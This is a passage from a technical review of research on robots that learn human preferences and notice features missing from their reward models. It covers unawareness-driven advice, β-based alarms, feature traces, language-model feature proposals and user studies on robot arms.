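Random search works only if the learner has a space to search, and for many gaps it has none. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farming system that has learned which barley seed and fertiliser to use. One year the crop comes up deformed. The cause is a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and the remedy is fungicide, but the system has no concept of either. It is unlikely to discover them by planting more barley, but a neighbouring farmer can explain both in a sentence.

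### Two contradictions that reveal a missing variable

In Innes and Lascarides' 2019 model, the learner carries out a task step by step and receives a numerical reward in each state. It can't see variables or take actions that it is unaware of. An expert knows the whole task but not what the learner believes, and mostly leaves it to learn by itself. The expert gives advice only if some minimum time has passed since the last advice, a better action was available, and the learner is doing badly. The learner is doing badly if its average shortfall from the best possible return exceeds a tolerance τ, or if it has failed to finish the task in a reasonable time.

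The advice always takes the form "In the last step, it would have been better to do this than that." The expert doesn't describe the situation in full, because that could involve many variables the learner has never heard of. The learner therefore takes "the last step" to mean the part of the situation it can see.

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee from a café. It has variables for its location and for whether it is carrying coffee, but none for rain. On Monday it sets off without an umbrella, and the expert tells it that fetching the umbrella would have been better than moving. The robot adopts this as a rule for every situation that looks the same. On Tuesday it fetches the umbrella, and the expert tells it that moving would have been better.

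| | Location | Carrying coffee | Raining (the robot can't see this) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Office | No | Yes | Fetch umbrella |
| Tuesday | Office | No | No | Move |

An infallible expert can't have been wrong on either day, so the two situations must differ in some way that the robot doesn't represent. It asks, "Which variable differs between these two situations?" Everything it can see was the same on both days, so any true answer gives it a new variable. When the expert answers "rain", the robot adds the variable and drops its two general rules, but keeps the weaker facts that each action is sometimes better in a situation that looks like this one. It has no record of whether it rained on Monday, so it has to learn the effect of rain from later days. If it had asked again which action was better in the office, it would have kept getting contradictory answers.

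Rewards can also reveal that the robot's model is missing a variable. Suppose the robot describes a finished delivery only by whether the user has coffee. It earns 1 for one delivery and 0.8 for another, because it arrived wet the second time. Both deliveries have the same description, so no function of "user has coffee" can give both rewards. The robot therefore asks, "Which variable that I don't already know about does the reward depend on?"

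Both contradictions count as proof only because the model contains no noise, meaning that the reward is always the same in the same state and the expert is always right. Under the Boltzmann model, a conflict could result from an ordinary mistake. The reward test also requires a numerical reward from the environment, whereas the robots discussed so far have to infer the reward from what people do. The advice test suits them better, since orders, comparisons and physical corrections all indicate that one option is better than another.

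*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), a companion paper on tasks with a single decision, adds another question. If a learner hears that a variable matters but finds no plausible place for it in its model of causes and effects, it asks what the variable directly affects.

### The guarantee and its limit

The theorem for step-by-step tasks concerns the learner's average shortfall from the best policy. As the number of steps grows without limit, the shortfall settles at a value no greater than τ, whatever part of the true list of variables and actions the learner started with. The argument has three parts:

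- While the shortfall is above τ, the expert keeps giving advice. If the best policy uses an action that the learner doesn't know, the advice eventually names it.
- Once the learner knows all the actions in the best policy, it can still be unable to distinguish two situations that call for different actions. Advice about them eventually conflicts, and the learner asks what differs.
- The question about rewards eventually gives the learner the correct reward for every state it can reach.

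The expert must be cooperative and infallible, and must share a formal language with the learner. Every variable must matter to the best policy, meaning that at least two situations differ only in that variable and have different best actions. The learner's initial list of variables may be incomplete but can't include any that don't belong to the task. The best policy must always reach the end of the task.

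The guarantee stops at τ because the expert gives no more advice once the learner's shortfall is within that tolerance. The learner then doesn't hear about new actions and can't notice conflicts. Lowering τ closes more gaps but causes more interruptions. Since the tolerance applies to an average, it can also hide rare but serious losses. If a missing variable makes the learner lose 0.8 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others, the average loss is 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever discover the variable.

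The theorem also gives no limit on how long discovery takes, and later gaps may take longer to surface than early ones. Advice conflicts only when two situations look the same to the learner. With one yes-or-no variable, the learner can distinguish only two situations, so conflicts come quickly. With twenty, it can distinguish more than a million and may wait a long time for a match. As in Milli and colleagues' test, a richer model makes the remaining gaps harder to notice.

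### Adding a variable without starting again

When the robot learns about rain, its earlier data contain no values for that variable. Innes and Lascarides considered using only the new data to score models that include rain, and the full data to score all other models. They rejected this because such comparisons tend to favour whichever model was scored on less data. Estimating the missing values would require repeated passes through the robot's whole history.

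Their learner instead discards the old data and keeps the conclusions, in the spirit of reverse Bayesianism. For each variable, it holds beliefs about which other variables influence it. Suppose the robot thought that whether it gets wet when it moves depends on its location (80%) or on nothing it knows of (20%). A setting ρ, equal to 0.1 in the experiments, fixes how much probability goes to explanations that include the new variable:

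| What determines getting wet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 80% | 72% |
| Nothing known | 20% | 18% |
| Location and rain | – | 8% |
| Rain | – | 2% |

The old explanations keep their ratio of four to one, and the new versions that include rain have the same ratio. The learner also converts its old estimates into a small number of imaginary observations, which new data soon outweigh. It doesn't change its estimate of how good each state is until it has evidence that rain makes a difference. A new action is simpler to add because the learner has never taken it and can model its effects from scratch.

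### What the simulations found

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems, using a program as the expert. Coffee-Robot has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which makes 256 combinations of state and action. The robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Its initial model included only one action, moving, and one variable, whether the owner had coffee. Factory has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations. The learner has to shape, paint and join two parts to the quality the customer wants, but its initial model included only four actions and treated joining the parts as the only goal.

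The learner converged on the best behaviour in 50 runs of Coffee-Robot (1,000 steps each) and 20 runs of Factory (10,000 steps each). A version that threw away its model after every discovery learned more slowly. The single-decision method gave similar results on random problems with up to 36 variables, over 100 runs of 5,000 trials each.

The experiments also show a drawback of tolerance. In Coffee-Robot, an expert with τ = 0.5 typically never revealed the action of fetching an umbrella, so the robot delivered the coffee but got wet. Staying dry added little reward, so the robot's total was almost the same as with a stricter expert. In the 36-variable problem, the most tolerant expert also withheld the last few useful actions, and the learner ended with a worse policy. These failures are small in terms of total reward, but people often leave side conditions like the umbrella out of a request,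 and the robot had no way to find out that it was missing one.

Neither paper includes a penalty for using the expert's time. With the minimum gap of ten steps used in Coffee-Robot, the expert could speak about a hundred times in one run, which is a lot to ask of a person.

### How well real people meet the conditions

The least realistic assumption is that the expert never makes mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong advice 5% of the time, and the robot isn't missing anything. Two pieces of advice about the same choice in the same situation will still conflict 9.5% of the time, and ten pieces will include at least one conflict about 40% of the time. The robot would then ask what differed between two situations that were identical in every way that matters. It could wait for several conflicts before asking, but it would then need a model of how often people err, and could use that model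 to mistake a real gap for human error. Both 2019 papers leave fallible experts to future work. Appelgren and Lascarides addressed this problem in 2021, in a study of robots that learn tasks from imperfect corrections.

Real people also differ from the simulated expert in the proof, who can calculate how much worse one action is than another in every state. A person may know that the robot did something wrong without knowing how much it matters, or may have no settled preference.

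The condition that every variable matters makes the question about differences easier to answer than it would be in practice. Monday and Tuesday also differed in the date, the temperature and what the owner was wearing, and a person could truthfully name any of these. In the formal problem, any answer helps because every variable on the list is relevant. The single-decision paper relaxes this condition by requiring the expert to name only variables that influence the reward. This seems reasonable to expect of people who know why they gave the advice, since someone who recommended the umbrella because of the rain will probably say so.

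A shared formal language is harder to obtain. *Enabling human-like task identification from natural conversation* (2020) argues that a non-expert may be unable to answer "What type of task is this?" because they don't know the robot's eleven categories. The robot instead asks about its most likely candidates, for example "Is this task similar to placing?" This helps when the right category is on the robot's list. If none of the candidates fits, the robot concludes that it needs an expert.

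Other researchers let the robot learn the person's words. In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019), the robot started with words such as "yellow" but no examples of the objects they describe, and it learned what the words meant through conversations. It was also meant to learn words such as "rattling", which it could not have learned in simulation. *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (2023) studies how a system can learn to recognise similar-looking kinds of object from a person's general statements about them.

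Such work addresses a step that the theorem assumes. In Innes and Lascarides' model, a learner can observe a variable once it hears the variable's name, but a real robot that hears "rain" still needs a way to tell whether it is raining.

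## Robot experiments: noticing a missing feature and asking to be taught it

Innes and Lascarides' learner could treat two conflicting pieces of advice as proof of a missing variable, because its expert never made mistakes. A robot that works with people can't be sure a variable is missing when someone pushes its arm in an unexpected direction, because the person may care about something the robot doesn't measure or may have pushed badly. The robot needs a measure of how poorly its goals explain what people do, and a rule for when the fit is poor enough to ask for help. Roboticists have used the fit parameter β for this and tried it on real robot arms with groups of a dozen people.

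### A low β under every goal

Instead of fixing β in advance, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights w. They published the method for physical corrections in 2018 and extended it to demonstrations in 2020. The robot holds a belief over every combination of the two and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new belief(w, β) ∝ P(what the person did | w, β) × old belief(w, β)

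If some set of weights explains the behaviour well, the robot assigns most of the probability to those weights with a high β. If no set does, the behaviour looks random under all of them, and a low β fits each one best. The robot can raise an alarm when the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every set of weights it considers.

β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so a low β could also mean that the weights are large. Bobu and colleagues rule this out by comparing only sets of weights with the same overall size (their squares add up to one).

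The earlier example, in which the robot measures only path length and the person cares only about the laptop, shows what this alarm can catch. If the person picks the longer path in a share p of the pairs, and p is at least a half, the best-fitting β for "likes long paths" is

β = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the answers split 5 to 5, the best-fitting β is zero. It is also zero for "likes short paths", so the alarm goes off. Estimating β also makes the robot less likely to become overconfident when the answers favor one side by chance. With β fixed at 1, a split of 21 to 15 made the robot 99.8% sure of a preference the person didn't have, which is odds of 403 to 1. The best-fitting β for that split is only 0.34, which lowers the odds to about 7.5 to 1.

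But when the answers split 8 to 2, β is 1.39, which is higher than the value of 1 that the robot assumed for someone who really likes long paths. Length predicts the person's choices well, so the robot has no evidence that a feature is missing.

### Demonstrations by twelve people

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. The arm carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated paths.

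In the first task, people demonstrated keeping the cup away from the laptop, a goal the robot could represent. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone, but the robot still found the right weights.

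In the second task, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. It spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights and put most of the probability on the lowest values of β. It did this with a single demonstration and with all 12 together, so an alarm would have worked as intended.

The method failed to notice the missing feature when people gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position. Some of their paths avoided the body and also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot became confident that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and one of these demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people really were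 avoiding the laptop. The correlation in the path-length example therefore also occurs with real people, although here some of them weakened it by moving differently.

The last task produced the opposite error. People tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. But the feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best possible path dropped straight to the tabletop and then stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. After one such demonstration, the robot was unsure of the weights, as it would be if a feature were missing. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weights and a reasonably high β.

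These four tasks show that β usually moves in the right direction. They don't provide an error rate for an alarm, because they compare patterns of belief, not whether an alarm would go off at a fixed threshold.

### Corrections, and learning less from them

A robot can analyse demonstrations at leisure, but it has to respond to a push straight away. Bobu and colleagues therefore use a faster estimate for corrections. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest one,

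β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ says how much people want to avoid effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push more or less straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little as a side effect, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far. For example, if the squared size of the push is 10 and the smallest possible value is 9, the difference is 1. If the smallest value is 2, the difference is 8, and β is an eighth as large.

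To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They then calculated β with different features removed from the robot's list, to compare pushes the robot could explain with pushes it couldn't. β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). This is good evidence of an average difference, but the difference is small, since that F value corresponds to about 2% of the variance. β was near zero for unexplained pushes but varied widely for explained ones, because some people corrected the robot more skilfully than others. A low β from a single push is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

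Bobu and colleagues used the recorded pushes to estimate how likely each value of β is when the robot knows the feature and when it doesn't. From these estimates, the robot can calculate the probability that it understands a new push and change its weights less when that probability is low, instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

They tested this in a user study with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature the person was trying to correct. Each participant worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed.

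When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret, meaning that its final behaviour was closer to what the person had asked for (p = 0.001). Its weights also changed less along the way (p = 0.0025), whereas the other robot kept adjusting weights unrelated to the correction. When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the two robots. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

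That last result makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning something false when a person straightens the cup, but it will tilt the cup again next time unless it asks to be taught that feature.

### Asking for feature traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turned the alarm into a request. The robot follows four steps:

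1. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates β.
2. If β is at or above the threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is below it, the robot asks for several feature traces, such as movements outwards from above the laptop.
3. The robot trains a small neural network on the traces and adds its output to the list of features, with a weight of zero.
4. It goes back to the push that it couldn't explain and uses it to update the weights, including the new one.

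The traces work because their order contains many comparisons. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value of the new feature φ than every later one. The network learns from pairs of states, using the same formula that describes people's choices:

P(state s has more of the feature than state s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

A trace of 21 states contains 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 such pairs, so ten traces contain 2,100. The robot also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. This adds 45 pairs of starting points and 45 pairs of end points, for a total of 2,190 training pairs. Pairs from the same trace overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 2,190 separate answers would, but the person only has to move the arm ten times.

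If a feature doesn't suit this pattern, the person can rate how strong it is at the start and end of a trace. Bobu and colleagues needed such ratings for the hardest of the six features they tested, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. In the longer 2022 version of the study, they note that distance from the table and from the laptop needed only four traces each when an expert provided them.

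The network's input was a list of 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects. When the researchers included orientations too, the network picked up accidental correlations and did not learn well, so they trained it on either positions or orientations. The robot received the laptop's position but had no feature for distance from the laptop, and feature traces taught it how to use the position information it already had.

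### Traces compared with demonstrations

A robot that notices a missing feature could instead ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and let a neural network learn the reward from raw states. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with such a network in three tasks, each with a different missing feature. The network also received the features the robot already knew, and it had more data because a demonstration contained more states than a trace.

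With expert teachers, the reward learned through feature traces was closer to the true one than the reward learned from demonstrations, at every amount of data tested (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). The robot also planned better paths with it across 100 combinations of start and goal. A demonstration shows only states on a good path, whereas the teacher deliberately starts a trace in a bad place, such as directly above the laptop. Each trace also concerns only one feature, so the robot doesn't have to work out what matters and how much it matters from the same data.

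Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method then taught three features, each giving ten traces per feature. They used a simulator because the pandemic prevented a study with the real arm. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The difference between their features and the experts' was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though with 12 people this doesn't show that they were equally good. Several participants knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to drag the simulated arm with a mouse.

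When the robot combined one of the novices' features with the features it already had, its reward was more accurate than the one learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Bobu and colleagues later tried building the whole reward from novices' features, using up to three at once, and found no reliable advantage over demonstrations. They suspect that the simulator partly explains this, but the result also suggests that errors in several learned features add up.

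In all these experiments, the researchers told the participants which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just pushed the arm should know why. This is plausible when the feature involves a laptop, but they acknowledge that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to teach. The experiments also assumed that the alarm had already gone off. They show that people can teach a missing feature when told what it is, but not whether people can identify it themselves after an alarm.

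Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the problem of an incomplete list of features by learning without one. They train several neural networks to score whatever the person showed the robot higher than slightly altered versions of it. The robot can also ask the person to rank paths, and it chooses the paths that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In simulations and a user study, it learned more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the task was new or unexpected. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list. But without listed features, the robot cannot use their poor fit as a sign that something is missing, and its questions will target what the networks lack only if their uncertainty is high there.

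### Missing, or badly learned?

β can also be low because one of the robot's existing features no longer works. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop in the middle of the table. The feature it learned may respond to the middle of the table rather than to the laptop. If someone moves the laptop to the side and a person then pushes the arm away from it, none of the robot's features explains the push. A robot that treats every low β as a sign of a missing feature would ask for ten traces and learn a second laptop feature, then perhaps a third the next time the laptop moved.

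*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tell the two cases apart. The robot measures how far the laptop has moved. It then shifts both its original path and the corrected one back by the same distance, as if the laptop were still in its old place, and recalculates β for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop and updates the feature's position to match the laptop's new one. If none does, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

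In the simulated example, the robot had one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, but didn't know which belonged to which object. At the laptop's new position, both features were zero before and after the push, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot therefore moved the laptop feature and didn't need to ask anything.

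This saves the person work, but the evidence is a worked example in simulation, without a study of how often the diagnosis is right. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature. It works most simply when the robot knows which object has moved, but otherwise the robot can try several candidates. It doesn't cover features that the robot learned wrongly from too little data.

### Letting a language model name the feature

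A robot could also guess which feature is missing. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a method in which a language model, GPT-4o, makes the guess. ALGAE starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. It learns weights from a person's demonstrations, plans the best path under those weights, and compares that path with one of the demonstrations. If they differ too much, the language model receives both paths, a description of the scene and the list of known features, and names one more feature that could explain the difference. The language model then writes code to calculate that feature, and the cycle repeats.

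Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in small grid worlds, on a simulated arm carrying coffee and on a real four-legged robot with an arm. They scored its paths on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. The table shows the simulated arm's scores when the goal was in a new place:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model proposes features and weights without seeing demonstrations | Network trained on raw states |
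|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Distance from table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

ALGAE did much better than the raw-state network throughout. It also did better than the language model alone, except on distance from the person. Without demonstrations, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features, and the robot then gave weight to things that didn't matter to the person. In the grid worlds, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00.

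The language model can propose a feature from outside the robot's hypothesis space because it has common sense that a robot with three features lacks. However, the prompt for the coffee task mentioned a fragile cup that might slip, and the scene contained only a few objects, which made the missing feature easier to find. A more serious limitation is that ALGAE decided when to stop by comparing the two paths using the true list of features, including those the robot was supposed to discover. This comparison revealed when a feature was missing, so the experiment tested only whether the language model could then find it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot behaves as desired.

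ALGAE works without asking the person any questions. This is convenient when the missing feature is common, but Peng and colleagues point out that the method works only if the language model's guess matches what the person wants. If someone keeps the cup away from one corner of the table because the table wobbles there, the robot may learn to avoid whatever stands in that corner. A robot could instead turn its guess into a question, such as "Are you keeping the cup away from the laptop?" The person could then reject a wrong guess with one word, whereas learning a feature from scratch takes ten traces.

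### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a person who knows which feature is missing may not be able to show it by moving the arm. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person changes the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. Since the arm's path stays the same, only the object that moved can explain why the movement became acceptable.

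In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the researchers' models could learn that only the laptop mattered when the traces came from arm movements. When the researchers instead gave traces by moving the laptop away, a new model that separately represented the arm's relation to each object learned a feature close to the true one. The original feature-trace method could not, and two other new models learned to avoid too wide an area.

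Another test used a conditional preference, that the robot should avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The original method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Models given this information learned the difference to varying degrees. But someone had to put "open" on the list of object properties, so a designer could still leave out a property that matters.

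Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and plan a user study to see how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. Their method begins when the robot already knows that it needs a new feature, so it improves how the robot asks for help but not how it notices that a feature is missing.

### False alarms, missed gaps and the threshold

If the robot raises an alarm when the best-fitting β is below ε, a higher ε causes more false alarms and a lower ε makes the robot overlook more missing features. The path-length example is simple enough to calculate both error rates, using three types of people. The first type likes long paths and chooses with β = 1, so an alarm is false. The other two care only about the laptop, so an alarm is correct. The path further from the laptop is also the longer one half the time for the second type and 80% of the time for the third.

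| Threshold ε | Answers | Alarm for someone who likes long paths | Alarm when laptop distance is unrelated to length | Alarm when the two agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 7% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% | 66% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 53% | 89% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 5% | 85% | under 1% |

With ten answers, no threshold works well. At a threshold of 0.5, the robot misses a third of the unrelated gaps and raises a false alarm for a quarter of the people whose goals its model already covers. If only one person in ten has a missing feature of the unrelated kind, 22% of the alarms are real. With forty answers, about 66% are real.

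The last column is more worrying because, at every threshold, the robot is less likely to raise an alarm for the person whose real goal resembles a liking for long paths than for the person who actually likes them. More answers of the same kind make this worse, because they confirm that length predicts the choices well. The robot can't search for pairs in which length and the unknown feature conflict, but it could at least vary the scenes in which it asks, since the two may conflict in some of them. Bobu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that larger hypothesis spaces need more varied data.

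A low β can also have more than one cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and Lourenço and colleagues also leave this problem open. The right response depends on the cause. Horter and colleagues propose adjusting β for cognitive bias when language models learn from people's comparisons, so that the system gives less weight to judgements that bias has probably distorted. Under their interpretation, the robot should trust the person's answer less, but if a feature is missing, it should take the same answer seriously and ask what it was about.

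Researchers have set thresholds mostly by calibration. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggest trying a few simulated paths for which the right answer is known. For corrections, they use recorded pushes from people whose intentions they know, and say they can't yet automate this step. Both methods need examples of gaps the designer has already thought of. An unforeseen feature might be more strongly correlated with the known ones than any of the examples, and the robot would then miss it more often than the calibration suggests.

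The threshold should also depend on how much work an alarm creates for the person. Lourenço and colleagues recommend requiring more confidence when safety matters, which means accepting more false alarms. That is reasonable if an alarm leads to a short question, but much less so if it leads to a request for ten feature traces. A robot could use a high threshold for asking "Did you push me because of something I don't know about?" and a lower one for asking the person to teach a feature. The short question would also help distinguish between rival explanations, since the person usually knows whether the push was a mistake, but none of these studies tested it.

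A single β for all features can't show that a person taught one feature well and neglected another. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature, which can show this, but only for features already on the robot's list. In later work, they assume that such a list exists, whether a designer wrote it, the robot learned it or a language model produced it from a task description.

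## Robot experiments: asking about features that were poorly taught

When a feature varies widely across demonstrations, the person may have neglected it or not care about it. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues presented a robot that finds such features in its list and asks about them. In October, they changed how it asks.

### Why more demonstrations don't help

Bobu and colleagues could estimate a single β for a person's behaviour because they compared only sets of weights with the same overall size. That constraint isn't enough when each feature has its own β. With four features, there are eight unknowns, four βᵢ and four wᵢ, but the demonstrations can determine at most the four products βᵢwᵢ. Fixing the size of the weights removes only one unknown.

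Suppose two paths differ only in that one passes a unit further from the laptop. The Boltzmann model gives these probabilities for four different people:

| Person | Weight on laptop distance | β while teaching | Takes the further path | Takes it after a question raises β to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, but ignores the laptop | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cares, but is distracted | 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
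| Cares slightly | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 62% |

The person who ignores the laptop while teaching behaves just like the one who doesn't care about it, and the distracted person behaves like the one who cares slightly. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the 50% or 62% estimate more precise. Asking about the laptop draws the person's attention to it, so their next demonstrations reflect how much they care about it.

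This works only if asking about a feature doesn't change the weight the person gives it. If someone decides that the laptop must be important because the robot mentioned it, the last column no longer measures what they wanted before the robot asked.

### Finding the features with too much spread

The robot first calculates how much each feature varied across the demonstrations. Suppose five demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 50, 20, 45 and 25 centimetres, and tilt the cup by 1, 2, 1, 3 and 3 degrees. The variances are 287.5 for distance and 1 for tilt. The robot can't compare these numbers directly, because the units differ and some features vary a lot even when the teacher is careful.

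Merker and colleagues therefore use simulation to find out what variance is normal for each feature. For every possible subset of the features, they simulate a demonstrator who attends closely to the features in the subset (β = 80 in the robot-arm simulation) and ignores the rest (β = 0). They repeatedly draw ten of this demonstrator's paths and record each feature's variance across them. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for demonstrators who didn't.

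The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compare every subset of features that the person might have neglected. Suppose a variance of 287.5 in laptop distance is six times as probable if the person neglected that feature as if they attended to it, while a variance of 1 in tilt is twenty times as probable if they attended to tilt as if they neglected it. If these are the only two features and every subset is equally likely at first, the probability that the person neglected only laptop distance is 6/7 × 20/21, or about 82%. The robot asks about the features in the most probable subset.

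The robot uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to filter out irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple. Given a description of the task and the list of features, the model keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to lead to a clearly bad outcome, and drops unclear cases. This also keeps the calculation small, since the number of subsets grows from 16 for four features to 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty.

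The filter strongly influences what the robot asks. The language model predicts what would matter to a typical person before the actual user has said anything. Someone who worries about a handmade bowl on the table would never get a question about it if the model classified bowls as irrelevant. The prompt mentioned the fragile cup, as ALGAE's did, and also said that a person was right next to the table, which made it easier to identify what mattered.

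The method can also overlook a feature that the teaching never tested. Merker and colleagues list this among the causes of poor teaching, for example when an obstacle always stands at the edge of the workspace. The distance to that obstacle may then vary little whether or not the teacher thinks about it, so a robot that looks for high variance would not ask about it.

### Asking for another demonstration

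Once the robot has named the neglected feature, it receives new demonstrations in which the person concentrates on the laptop and may be careless with the cup. In the old demonstrations, the person attended to the cup and forgot the laptop. If the robot treated both sets as equally reliable, the old demonstrations would pull the laptop's weight towards zero and the new ones would do the same to the cup's. It therefore assigns the laptop a low β in the old set and a high β in the new set, and does the reverse for the other features. Because both sets share the same weights, the robot can learn the laptop's weight mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the old ones.

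Merker and colleagues tested the full procedure on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused only on what the robot asked about. When the teacher had ignored one feature, the robot did better than robots that asked about random features, whichever feature it was, and nearly as well as a robot given the right feature in advance. When the teacher had ignored two, it still did better than the robots that asked at random, but how much better depended on the pair. It also did at least as well as those robots when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

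Neglecting height above the table did little harm because paths that were good on the other three features often scored well on height too. A wide spread therefore doesn't always mean the robot will behave badly.

Like the simulated demonstrators used for the reference distributions, the simulated teachers either attended to a feature or ignored it completely. A real teacher's attention can drift within a single demonstration, and features are often correlated. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out both.

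They also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real arm carrying a mug. The robot began with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person, and asked for three more in one of three ways. It gave no guidance, or showed the path it currently thought best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant did both tasks under all three conditions and then reported which features they had emphasised, which gives 24 reports per condition:

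| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward | Emphasised only the neglected feature | Emphasised it along with others | Emphasised only other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The difference in reward is statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001) but small on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. Watching the robot's mistake did not reliably help people identify it. They emphasised the wrong features in nine of 24 cases, compared with four when the robot showed them nothing.

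The gain depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues turned off the separate βs, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the separate βs in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). But a robot that hadn't named a feature would have no good reason to apply them, because it couldn't tell what the person was attending to. So the question probably helped mainly by determining how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The evidence that it also produced better demonstrations is weaker.

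People changed what they demonstrated, but not always in the same direction. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed a safe working distance and moved the arm closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept it as far away as they could. The spread in laptop distance between participants was more than twice as large as without guidance, and the spread in distance to the person was more than four times as large. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name. The robot could also ask what distance is too close.

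The study didn't test whether the robot could notice that a feature had been neglected, because the experimenters always gave it the right feature to name. It also didn't include anyone who was indifferent to a feature, such as a person who really doesn't mind the laptop, even though that possibility is the reason the robot needs to ask. The experimenters told all the participants to care about all four objectives, and in the simulations the only features with zero weight were the distractions that the language model was supposed to remove.

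### Replacing the demonstration with a comparison

Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload, which is unsurprising because they still had to guide the arm through the same movement. In their October follow-up, Merker and colleagues have the robot generate pairs of paths and ask the person to choose between them.

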